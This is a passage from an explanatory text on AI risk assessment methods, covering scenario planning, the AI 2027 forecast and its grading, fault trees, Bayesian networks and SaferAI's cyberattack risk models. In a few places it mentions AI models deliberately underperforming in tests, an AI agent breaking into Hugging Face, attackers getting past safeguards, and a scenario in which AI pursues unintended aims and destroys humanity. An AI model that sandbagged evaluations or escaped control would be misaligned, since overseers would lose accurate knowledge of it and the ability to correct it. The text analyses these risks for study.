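A group can discuss four scenarios in an afternoon, but the scenarios leave out every factor that is not on the two axes. For example, the table does not cover an agent that breaks in without a criminal directing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The method also works badly if the two uncertainties are linked. If skilled agents help suppliers find and repair weaknesses, "siege" is less plausible than the table suggests by giving all four scenarios equal space.

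The second method, morphological analysis, can handle more variables. The analyst lists them, gives each a few possible states, and discards contradictory combinations. Five variables with three states each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Suppose one variable has the state "anyone can download the best models" and another has the state "developers can switch off any agent". These can't both be true, so the analyst discards the 27 combinations that contain both.

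Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, cite a much larger example by Kilian and colleagues, who used a related technique called cross-impact analysis. Their 14 variables have more than 15 million possible combinations, too many for anyone to read, but only about 1,000 pairs of states to compare. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts on each variable and used a computer to reduce the answers to four scenarios. These scenarios describe clusters of expert opinion, so they can be no more reliable than those opinions.

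Checking states in pairs can also miss a contradiction among three of them. Suppose criminals have the best models, developers let nobody else use those models, and nobody has stolen one. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three.

The third method starts from the harm and works backwards. In the fishbone method, which Koessler and Schuett recommend, analysts draw a diagram from a risk to its sources by repeatedly asking "how might that occur?" For the six hospitals, the questions might go like this:

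1. How could all six be shut for a week? Their records are unavailable, and the backups fail too.
2. How could both fail? The same supplier runs the records and the backups, and an intruder has the supplier's passwords.
3. How could an intruder get them? An agent finds them in an old test system, or an employee gives them away.

Both answers to the third question involve the shared supplier, so keeping backups elsewhere would help in both cases. This method finds only the causes of harms that somebody has already imagined. Reasoning forward from a new technology can identify harms that nobody had listed, which is one reason Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques.

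### Using scenarios without probabilities

Writing out each step of a scenario can expose assumptions that a plan leaves unstated. For example, a hospital's emergency plan may send patients to the nearest hospital that is still open, which assumes that only one attack happens at a time. Planners may overlook this assumption until someone describes six hospitals closing on the same morning.

Analysts can also use scenarios to choose which early signs to watch for. A good sign is much more probable in one scenario than in the others. More attempted break-ins would be a poor sign of "siege", because they would also occur in "race". A growing delay between finding weaknesses and fixing them would distinguish the two. It helps to agree in advance how long a delay would count, since people who have already chosen a policy may otherwise explain away each long delay.

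A third use is to look for policies that work well across several futures. The table gives invented costs for one hospital, in millions of dollars. Each cost includes the measure itself and the damage from attacks. An option's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best option in the same scenario.

| Option | Calm | Leaks | Race | Siege | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 4 | 6 | 40 | 29 |
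| Isolate vital systems and practise working on paper | 3 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Replace all old software | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Isolating the vital systems is the cheapest option only in the "race" scenario, but in the others it costs at most $3 million more than the cheapest option. The hospital can make this comparison without knowing how likely each scenario is.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi applies a similar test to plans for superintelligence. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

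The choice of scenarios can decide the result, however. Without "siege", changing nothing would have the smallest regret. And if only "calm" and "siege" were possible, with a probability p for "siege", changing nothing would cost less on average when

40p < 3(1 − p) + 12p

which means p < 10 per cent, roughly. A hospital with little money would want to know whether p is 1 or 20 per cent. Touzet and colleagues accordingly hold that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs, and they want analysts to attach numbers to the steps.

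### Sets of futures and a single dated path

Governments usually publish scenarios in sets meant to cover very different outcomes. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science described five possible worlds of 2030, from one in which AI disappoints to others with highly capable systems whose safety is in doubt. A more recent OECD set has four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. A ministry can test a policy against each scenario in such a set. But a set that ranges from stalling to acceleration can hardly turn out wrong, so comparing it with later events is a poor test of the judgement behind it.

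*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells one detailed story, with dates and quantities, about a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI systems increasingly do its AI research. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, 2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, describes an ending in which AI destroys humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

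Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the hopeful ending second, as an alternative branch from roughly the same premises. Their stated aim was predictive accuracy, and they wanted people to be able to check years later who had been right.

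*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered the single most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median because a forecast may peak in 2027 and have a long tail of later years. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and every other year less, still thinks artificial general intelligence will probably not arrive that year.

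### How the authors graded AI 2027

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The average conceals large differences:

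- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted rise.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The valuation of $500 billion came in October, four months late.
- The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, or 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published. The published curve contained an error.

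The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Counting all 15 predictions separately would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less central. Their argument is reasonable, but a critic could also defend counting the predictions separately.

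To turn a pace into a date, divide the time that the scenario allows by the pace. The scenario has AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65 per cent of the pace, this becomes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

The calculation assumes that one number describes the whole path. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

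They have since revised the grade several times. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace was more like 75 per cent as of July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. For that update they removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain part of the increase.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

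The November revision relies heavily on METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data on real research tasks supports nearly the opposite conclusion. METR and Naam rely on different measures at different companies, so AI could be ahead of the scenario on one measure and behind it on the other.

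### Why the grade leaves the claims about harm untested

Even a perfect score for 2025 would be weak evidence that AI will destroy humanity. Both endings follow from the same opening, so for the events of 2025

P(events, if the race ending is true) / P(events, if the slowdown ending is true) ≈ 1

Someone who thinks AI will advance this quickly but remain obedient would expect the same events. Fast progress means safeguards would have to work sooner, but it does not settle whether they will work.

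The harmful ending depends on further claims, for example that the systems come to pursue aims their developers reject, and that nobody stops them in time. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that benchmarks and revenue can be graded rigorously, whereas nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong. (A model is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intend.) The comment goes slightly too far, because experiments on how models behave can provide some evidence earlier. The scenario also made one relevant prediction, that incidents in 2025 would be less extreme than those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots had turned on users unprompted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* lists the "MechaHitler" episode, involving xAI's chatbot Grok, as a possible counterexample, but leaves open whether it should count, since users had partly provoked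 it.

### Detail makes a story convincing and less probable

The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction, as HotNews.ro reports. A more precise objection comes from probability theory. Suppose a story has five independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or 33 per cent. Every further detail lowers the probability, yet it often makes the story easier to picture and believe. In the AI Impacts survey, for instance, researchers gave a higher probability to extinction when the question named a cause.

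Details in a good story are rarely independent, because each event makes the next more likely. If the first has an 80 per cent chance and each of the other four has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of

0.8 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.65

Dependence can soften the objection, but it can't remove it. A story is never more probable than its least probable part.

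Defenders of scenarios reply that the story stands for a family of similar paths, so nobody should expect every detail to come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues call AI 2027 one of many possible futures. If the ending requires only two specific details out of the five independent ones, the probability of the family is 0.8², or 64 per cent, about twice that of the exact story. How AI 2027 ends depends heavily on whether AI can take over AI research, and probably little on whether the leading company resembles OpenBrain.

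An analyst can defend a detailed scenario as one example of a family of similar paths to the same ending, and can test this defense by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the ending still follows. If the ending depends on every detail, the family is no more probable than the scenario itself, and the defense fails. It also fails when people act on a particular detail. A government that plans for a crisis in 2027 is relying on that date, even if many similar paths lead to a crisis in 2031.

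The reply is also uninformative if the family of scenarios has no boundary. In "China Wakes Up", part of AI 2027's story for mid-2026, China's leadership brings the country's AI projects together. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and his coauthors judged this part more of a miss, but he still considered the world roughly on track for the scenario, only slower. He may be right, but his method has no rule for how many misses, or which ones, would show that the world had left the family. Stating such a rule in advance would let readers tell a delayed scenario from a failed one.

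## Risk models that join the evidence together

A risk model turns a scenario into an estimate by setting out the steps from hazard to harm, as a chain or a network, and assigning a probability or a size to each. The evidence for each step can come from a different source. For attacks on a hospital, an analyst might use incident records for the number of attempts, a benchmark for the attackers' skill, and expert judgment for the chance that staff react in time.

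### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Suppose one criminal group will attack a hospital in the next year, and the hospital wants to know how likely the attack is to shut it down for a week. The numbers in this example are invented.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. The group could get into the network by stealing a password or by exploiting a weakness that nobody has repaired. Either is enough, so the analyst connects them with an OR gate. If their probabilities are 10 and 20 per cent and they are independent, the chance of a break-in is

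1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28

An AND gate connects causes that must all occur, and their probabilities multiply.

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, here the break-in, and branches at each point where more than one outcome is possible. Suppose staff spot half of all intruders in time, and the backups work three times out of four.

| Staff spot the intruder | Backups work | Outcome | Probability |
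|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Brief disruption | 0.28 × 0.5 = 14% |
| No | Yes | Closed for a day | 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 10.5% |
| No | No | Closed for a week | 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 3.5% |

A Bayesian network can also include a cause that several steps share. It shows each variable as a node and each influence as an arrow, and every node has a table of probabilities for each state of the nodes that point to it. In this example, the group is equally likely to have a skilled AI agent or a clumsy one, and the agent's skill affects two steps:

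| | Skilled agent | Clumsy agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks in | 46% | 10% | 28% |
| Escapes notice once inside | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The averages are the same as in the trees, but the chance of an unnoticed break-in is now

0.5 × 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.194

instead of 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14, because the agents that get in are mostly the ones that hide well. The chance of a week's closure rises from 3.5 to 4.9 per cent.

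Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards. If the police warn the hospital that the group has got in, the probability that its agent is skilled rises from 50 per cent to 0.23/0.28, or 82 per cent. This also changes the estimates for all later steps that depend on skill.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its margins of error

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault and event trees, according to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues. Event trees traced accidents forwards, for example from a burst pipe through each safety system that might fail. Fault trees gave the chance that each system would fail.

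The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, the reactor at Three Mile Island lost coolant through a stuck valve, and operators made the accident worse. The study had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, so it was more useful for finding a plant's weak points than for estimating how often disasters would happen.

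*Quantitative AI risk assessment a starting point*, a post about nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks, cites the Reactor Safety Study as a precedent and says its own first estimates will probably be imperfect too.

### How small gains multiply

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to extort money from hospitals, and each attempt requires four steps: getting in, spreading through the network, avoiding detection and locking the files. If the steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, each given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the expected number of successful attacks is

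100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3

Now suppose AI raises each probability by a fifth, to 0.6, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.6:

100 × 0.6 × 0.48 × 0.36 × 0.6 ≈ 6.2

The number of successful attacks has doubled, although AI improved no single step by more than 20 per cent. If AI also raised the number of attempts and the damage per success by 20 per cent each, total damage would triple, because the six increases multiply (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). A developer that tests each skill separately and finds only modest uplift could overlook this increase.

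Small improvements in defence multiply in the same way. Reducing each of the original four probabilities by a fifth leaves only 1.2 successes a year. Increases are limited, however, because a step that already succeeds nine times out of ten cannot become 20 per cent more likely to succeed.

### Six steps from a scenario to a damage estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI and their colleagues, describes how to build such a model with real evidence:

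1. **Scenario.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. The paper's examples for cyberattacks give 560 combinations. Analysts discard the implausible ones and keep a small set that represents the rest.
2. **Decomposition.** They split the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They then divide the probability of success into steps that an expert can estimate.
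3. **Baseline without AI.** Past incidents, base rates and case studies provide a value for each factor when attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. **Measurable indicators.** Analysts choose a benchmark that is relevant to each factor. Human trials would be more informative, but they cost more, and their results apply only to the AI models tested.
5. **Elicited uplift.** As in the malware workshop, experts estimate each factor for about five levels of benchmark performance. The answers form a curve from benchmark performance to the factor, so analysts can look up a new AI model without another round of interviews.
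6. **Simulation.** A computer draws a random value for every factor from the range one expert considers plausible, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times, with different experts, to get a distribution of annual damage.

Simulation can give a very different answer from multiplying the experts' best guesses. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method uses a distribution with the mean

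μ = (a + 4m + b)/6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert thinks that there are between 10 and 200 criminal groups, and most likely 30, the mean is 55. A calculation based on the best guess alone would leave out nearly half of the expected attackers.

The second step requires a compromise over how finely to split each stage. Smaller parts are easier to match to a benchmark and show more clearly where a defence would help. But an expert who judges a whole stage, such as getting into a network, can draw on knowledge of many ways to do it, including some an analyst would forget to list. The paper therefore advises against splitting a stage when data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

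### Nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine scenarios. They rated attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

| Attackers | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Organisations with money or valuable data |
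| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | The same |
| OC2 | Phishing and password-stealing malware | The same |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | The same |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure facilities |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure facilities |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that changes its form | Targets of interest to states |

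The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. Each model includes only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. The models measure harm as economic damage in dollars, even for sabotage that could also kill people.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. It rose much further for a hypothetical AI model that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently benefited more from AI. All four factors contributed to the increase, so AI appeared to raise both the number of attacks and their quality. The tactics with the most uplift were gaining access, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

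The benchmarks are a weak basis for some of these results. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests persuasion, which matters most in phishing. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one scenario. For the rest, Murray and colleagues relied on language models playing experts, with one human checking for implausible values. Where they compared the two, the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans, and the gap grew for more capable AI.

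The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by modifying a model they can download. That assumption raises the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The finding that several kinds of uplift contribute is probably more reliable than any of the dollar figures, although it depends on the same estimates.

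### A reviewer and three false estimates

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model's baseline. The SaferAI researchers tested whether such reviews catch errors by changing three of the twelve probabilities in the model of ransomware attacks on small companies and rewriting the reasons given for them to match. They told the reviewer only that some values might be false.

| Step | Original | False value | Reviewer's response |
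|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer questioned all three altered estimates and moved each toward its original value. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats this as a demonstration that the process works, at least for cyberattacks. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person who had been warned to look for mistakes. The paper prints his comments on only the three altered steps, so readers cannot tell how many of the nine genuine estimates he also disputed.

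The experiment does illustrate why reviewers should see the individual steps. The three original values multiply to 0.32 and the false ones to 0.19. Two errors pushed the result up and one pushed it down, so a reviewer who saw only the product would have had little reason to suspect that all three numbers were wrong.

### Broad bands and risk thresholds

Other researchers doubt that such precise inputs make sense for AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, cables and transformers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network into such parts. An AI system may also fail through a sequence of events that nobody included in the tree.

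They therefore ask for bands that cover orders of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", instead of a single probability. To find hazards, assessors examine the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. This search is more likely than SaferAI's selection of common attacks to turn up an unfamiliar hazard, although *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

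Broad bands reflect an analyst's uncertainty, but multiplying them produces a much broader band. If the highest value in each of three bands is ten times the lowest, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start with how a developer must decide whether a new AI model poses an intolerable risk. They found that most companies' safety frameworks defined the threshold with words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and treated it as a yes-or-no test of capability. A few were more exact, such as the framework from the AI company Magic, which used a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

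Their proposal is a Bayesian network that estimates how close a model is to such a threshold. Its nodes can include the quality of AI-written malware, attackers' habits and the strength of defences. An expert's estimate counts as a certain number of imaginary observations, which analysts then combine with real ones. For instance, if an expert says 30 per cent with a confidence worth 20 observations, and a test then finds 12 successes in 20 attempts, the new estimate is

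(6 + 12) / (20 + 20) = 45 per cent

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold. Their network can represent defences and shared causes better than a simple chain can, but it requires more probabilities. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of their 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

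### When steps succeed or fail together

Suppose analysts do not know how good an AI agent is at two steps of an attack. For each step, its success rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two rates are unrelated, there are four equally likely combinations, and the average chance that both steps succeed is

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.25

If one underlying skill determines both rates, only two combinations are possible:

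(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.41

Each step has an average success rate of 0.5 in both cases. With four steps instead of two, the average chance that all of them succeed is 0.06 if the rates are unrelated and about five times as high, 0.33, if they rise and fall together.

Dependence has the opposite effect when the attacker needs only one of several routes to work. With two alternative routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent if the rates are unrelated and 59 per cent if they move together. An analyst therefore has to know how the steps connect to tell whether assuming independence makes the overall estimate too low or too high.

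For AI, assuming independence probably makes many attack chains look less risky than they are. Jackson and colleagues note in a workshop paper that an AI model that writes good malware is probably also good at evading detection, yet most current risk models treat such abilities as independent. One reason is that somebody would have to estimate the connection between each pair of factors. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten factors form 45.

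SaferAI's method accounts for some of the dependence between factors. Experts judge each step on the assumption that earlier ones have succeeded, and each simulation run uses a single expert's estimates, so one person's pessimism affects all the factors in that run. But the method leaves out some links, such as the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it succeeds more often.

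An error in the evidence can also affect many steps at once. If an AI model deliberately underperforms in tests, or testers fail to draw out its full abilities, every estimate based on its benchmark scores will be too low. Nuclear engineers call a single cause behind several failures a common-cause failure. In March 1975, for example, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

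### Missing pathways and long chains

No model covers every route to harm. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens in a way the model omits. If the listed routes give a 3.5 per cent chance of a week's closure and unlisted ones add an independent 2 per cent, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.035) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 5.4 per cent

SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity. Nobody can measure it directly, but zero is also a guess, and almost certainly too low.

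All nine cyber models begin with a human attacker who chooses a target, so none of them resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions that an AI agent could be the attacker, but in December 2025 it expected such new scenarios to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next year. The attack seven months later shows how quickly a list of scenarios can become incomplete. One attack does not refute the paper's forecast, though, since ordinary cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year by some estimates.

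Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe concluded that many current models may give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can justify action when the risk it indicates is already intolerable, and it can help compare defences, but a developer cannot use it to show that a system is safe enough. A model's total is a lower bound only if the analyst has not overestimated the risk from the routes it includes.

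Long chains can understate risk even when they include the right steps. Every added step lowers the total, as every added detail does in a scenario, yet an attacker who fails at one step often tries again or finds a way round it. In the earlier example with four steps and 3 successes a year, suppose the attackers get a second, independent try at each step. The probabilities become 0.75, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.75, and the expected number of successes rises to

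100 × 0.75 × 0.64 × 0.51 × 0.75 ≈ 18

The six-fold increase comes entirely from how the analyst defined a step. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts for the chance that a tactic succeeds over the whole attack, however often the attacker uses it. This makes the estimate harder, because the experts have to imagine the retries themselves.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment a starting point* doubts that multiplication adds much and would prefer to ask experts directly about total damage. The commenter also says that the number of attacks could rise sharply once an attack becomes very profitable, which a simple product doesn't capture. For example, if the success rate doubles and that attracts twice as many attempts, successful attacks quadruple.

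Asking experts directly for the total damage avoids some of these errors, but it hides why they disagree. Two experts who expect damage of $10 million and $1 billion may agree about AI's skill and differ only about the number of criminals, which investigators could look into. Analysts can ask for both the total and the steps. A large gap between the direct estimate and the one calculated from the steps would suggest that the steps leave out a route to harm or that the experts gave the total too little thought.

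### Keeping a model up to date

Most risk models describe one attack against one level of defence, although defenders repair weaknesses and attackers change their methods, sometimes within a single attack that lasts for weeks. Analysts can add time and the defenders' responses to a model, but each addition needs more estimates, and they have little data for the estimates they already use.

SaferAI's curves are supposed to keep a risk model useful as AI improves, because an analyst can look up the effect of a higher benchmark score. This works only until AI models saturate the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 per cent of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, solved 60 per cent. The baseline also goes out of date, because attackers who work without AI are becoming harder to find.

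Workshop participants generally favoured updates in response to events, not only on fixed dates. Such events include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, or a test result that contradicts an assumption. To notice a contradiction, analysts need a record of the assumption and evidence behind each number. For example, if the hospital's model assumes that attackers need three days to exploit a newly published weakness, somebody should recalculate the risk after a report of an attack within three hours of publication.

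### Validation without a catastrophe

Flood insurers can check their models against decades of floods, but waiting for AI catastrophes to check a model would defeat its purpose. Aviation has a similar problem. Under US guidance, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Nobody can test a new design for that long, so engineers test its parts and use the results to calculate how often such failures would occur.

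AI researchers can do something similar by checking one part of a model against evidence, which is called partial validation. Suppose a model of biological risk assumed that the AI of mid-2025 would make novices five times as likely to complete the core laboratory tasks. The trial with 153 novices would count against that assumption, because the upper end of its 95 per cent interval was 2.62 times. The trial would not test the rest of the model.

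Such a check is more convincing if modellers publish their prediction before the trial, as the SaferAI researchers hope to do. One of their ransomware models also implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, criminals will launch substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them. Security firms could test this prediction, but even a clear rise would not prove that AI caused it, because criminals' habits change at the same time as AI does.

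Total damage would be a poorer test. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that the data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI, because victims under-report attacks and definitions keep changing. A model that predicts a 10 per cent rise could be wrong without anyone noticing. A tenfold rise should be visible, so if a model predicted one and it didn't appear, analysts would have good reason to revise the model.

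Agreement between methods is weaker evidence. SaferAI's simulated experts judged the same AI models using two different benchmarks, and the two sets of estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The estimates were consistent, but both sets could be wrong in the same way.

### Sensitivity analysis and the use of several models

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. The analyst varies one input across its plausible range, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the total. For the four-step example, with invented ranges:

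| Input | Range | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 20 to 500 | 0.6 to 15 |
| Chance of avoiding detection | 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 to 4 |

Better data on the number of attempts would reduce the uncertainty far more than another test of how well the AI hides. The cyber models support this, since the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

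The same analysis can identify a bottleneck. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models self-spreading malware like WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused worldwide damage in 2017. It identifies the main obstacle as finding a weakness in widely used software that lets the worm take control of a computer without any action by its user. Developers can test whether an AI system can find such weaknesses instead of relying on a general hacking score.

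Varying one input at a time can miss changes that are dangerous only in combination. Shapley values, a method from game theory, account for these interactions by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the analyst could change the inputs. If the ranking of inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent. None of these methods can reveal a pathway missing from the model.

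Workshop participants therefore expected the field to need several models with different structures. Suppose three models estimate annual damage to hospitals at $5 million, $40 million and $300 million, but in all three, separate backups prevent more damage than staff training. A hospital with money for only one measure can choose the backups without knowing which estimate is right. A regulator whose limit is $100 million still cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable, and should find out which assumption makes the third model's estimate so much higher than the others.

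Weather forecasters combine their models by giving more weight to those with a better record. Models of AI catastrophe have no record, so analysts who wanted to average them would have to choose the weights by judgment. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share inputs. If three models all rely on Cybench, for example, a mistake in interpreting its scores would affect all three.

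## Weighing evidence from different disciplines

The evidence behind one risk model can include a laboratory trial, a hacking demonstration and employment records. Researchers in these fields have different standards of proof, so an economist may dismiss a result that a security specialist finds decisive. An analyst who combines their work has to know which claim each result supports, and whether sources that agree are based on different evidence.

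### Standards of proof in medicine, security and economics

Medical researchers trust randomised controlled trials most. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor who gives ten people a drug and sees eight recover has learned little. In a trial, researchers choose at random who gets the drug. The patients who get it and those who don't are then alike on average in everything else, so a large difference in recovery is probably due to the drug.

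Security specialists often accept a single working demonstration as evidence. If a researcher claims that an intruder can get into a hospital's records system, and then gets in, they don't ask for a control group, because the break-in would not have happened by chance and colleagues can repeat the steps. One success also refutes a supplier's claim that nobody can break in.

Economists can rarely decide at random who gets a new technology. They look instead for natural experiments, events that affect some people and not others for reasons unconnected with the outcome. There was a possible one in June 2026, which Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) mention in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. A US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. An economist could compare software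 firms that relied on these models with firms that used a competitor's. If output fell by 8 per cent in the first group and 2 per cent in the second (invented figures), the estimated effect of losing the models would be

8 − 2 = 6 percentage points

This assumes that output in both groups would have changed equally without the directive. Firms can also postpone some work for 18 days, so the result would be a poor guide to what they would produce if they never had such models.

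Experts from different fields can also interpret the same data differently. In the trial with 153 laboratory novices, a medical researcher would compare the success rates with and without AI and find no significant difference. A security specialist might notice that nine novices completed all three core tasks, five of them without AI, and conclude that some novices can do the work. Both are correct, but only the medical researcher's comparison concerns the effect of AI.

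### What one demonstration proves

A successful demonstration proves that the success rate is above zero. To estimate the rate, an analyst also needs to know how many attempts the researchers made, which a recording of the successful one does not show.

Suppose two analysts disagree about an agent. One thinks it gets into a well-defended hospital in 10 per cent of attempts, the other in 0.1 per cent. If the researchers made one attempt and it succeeded, the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is

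0.1 / 0.001 = 100

Now suppose they made 5,000 independent attempts and reported only that at least one had succeeded. The ratio becomes

(1 − 0.9⁵⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 1 / 0.993 ≈ 1.01

The demonstration no longer helps settle the dispute, because an agent with either success rate would almost certainly have got in at least once. It still gives the hospital a good reason to repair the weakness. An insurer setting a premium needs the number of attempts and an estimate of how many criminals will try.

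### What a list of 1,725 risks leaves out

Researchers in different fields also use the same word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model that leaks personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to bring the competing lists of AI risks together in one database, which they have updated since. They proceeded as follows:

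1. They searched databases and reference lists, asked experts for suggestions, and found 17,288 records.
2. They screened 7,945 of them with software that learns which titles and abstracts are relevant, and stopped when it was unlikely to find many more.
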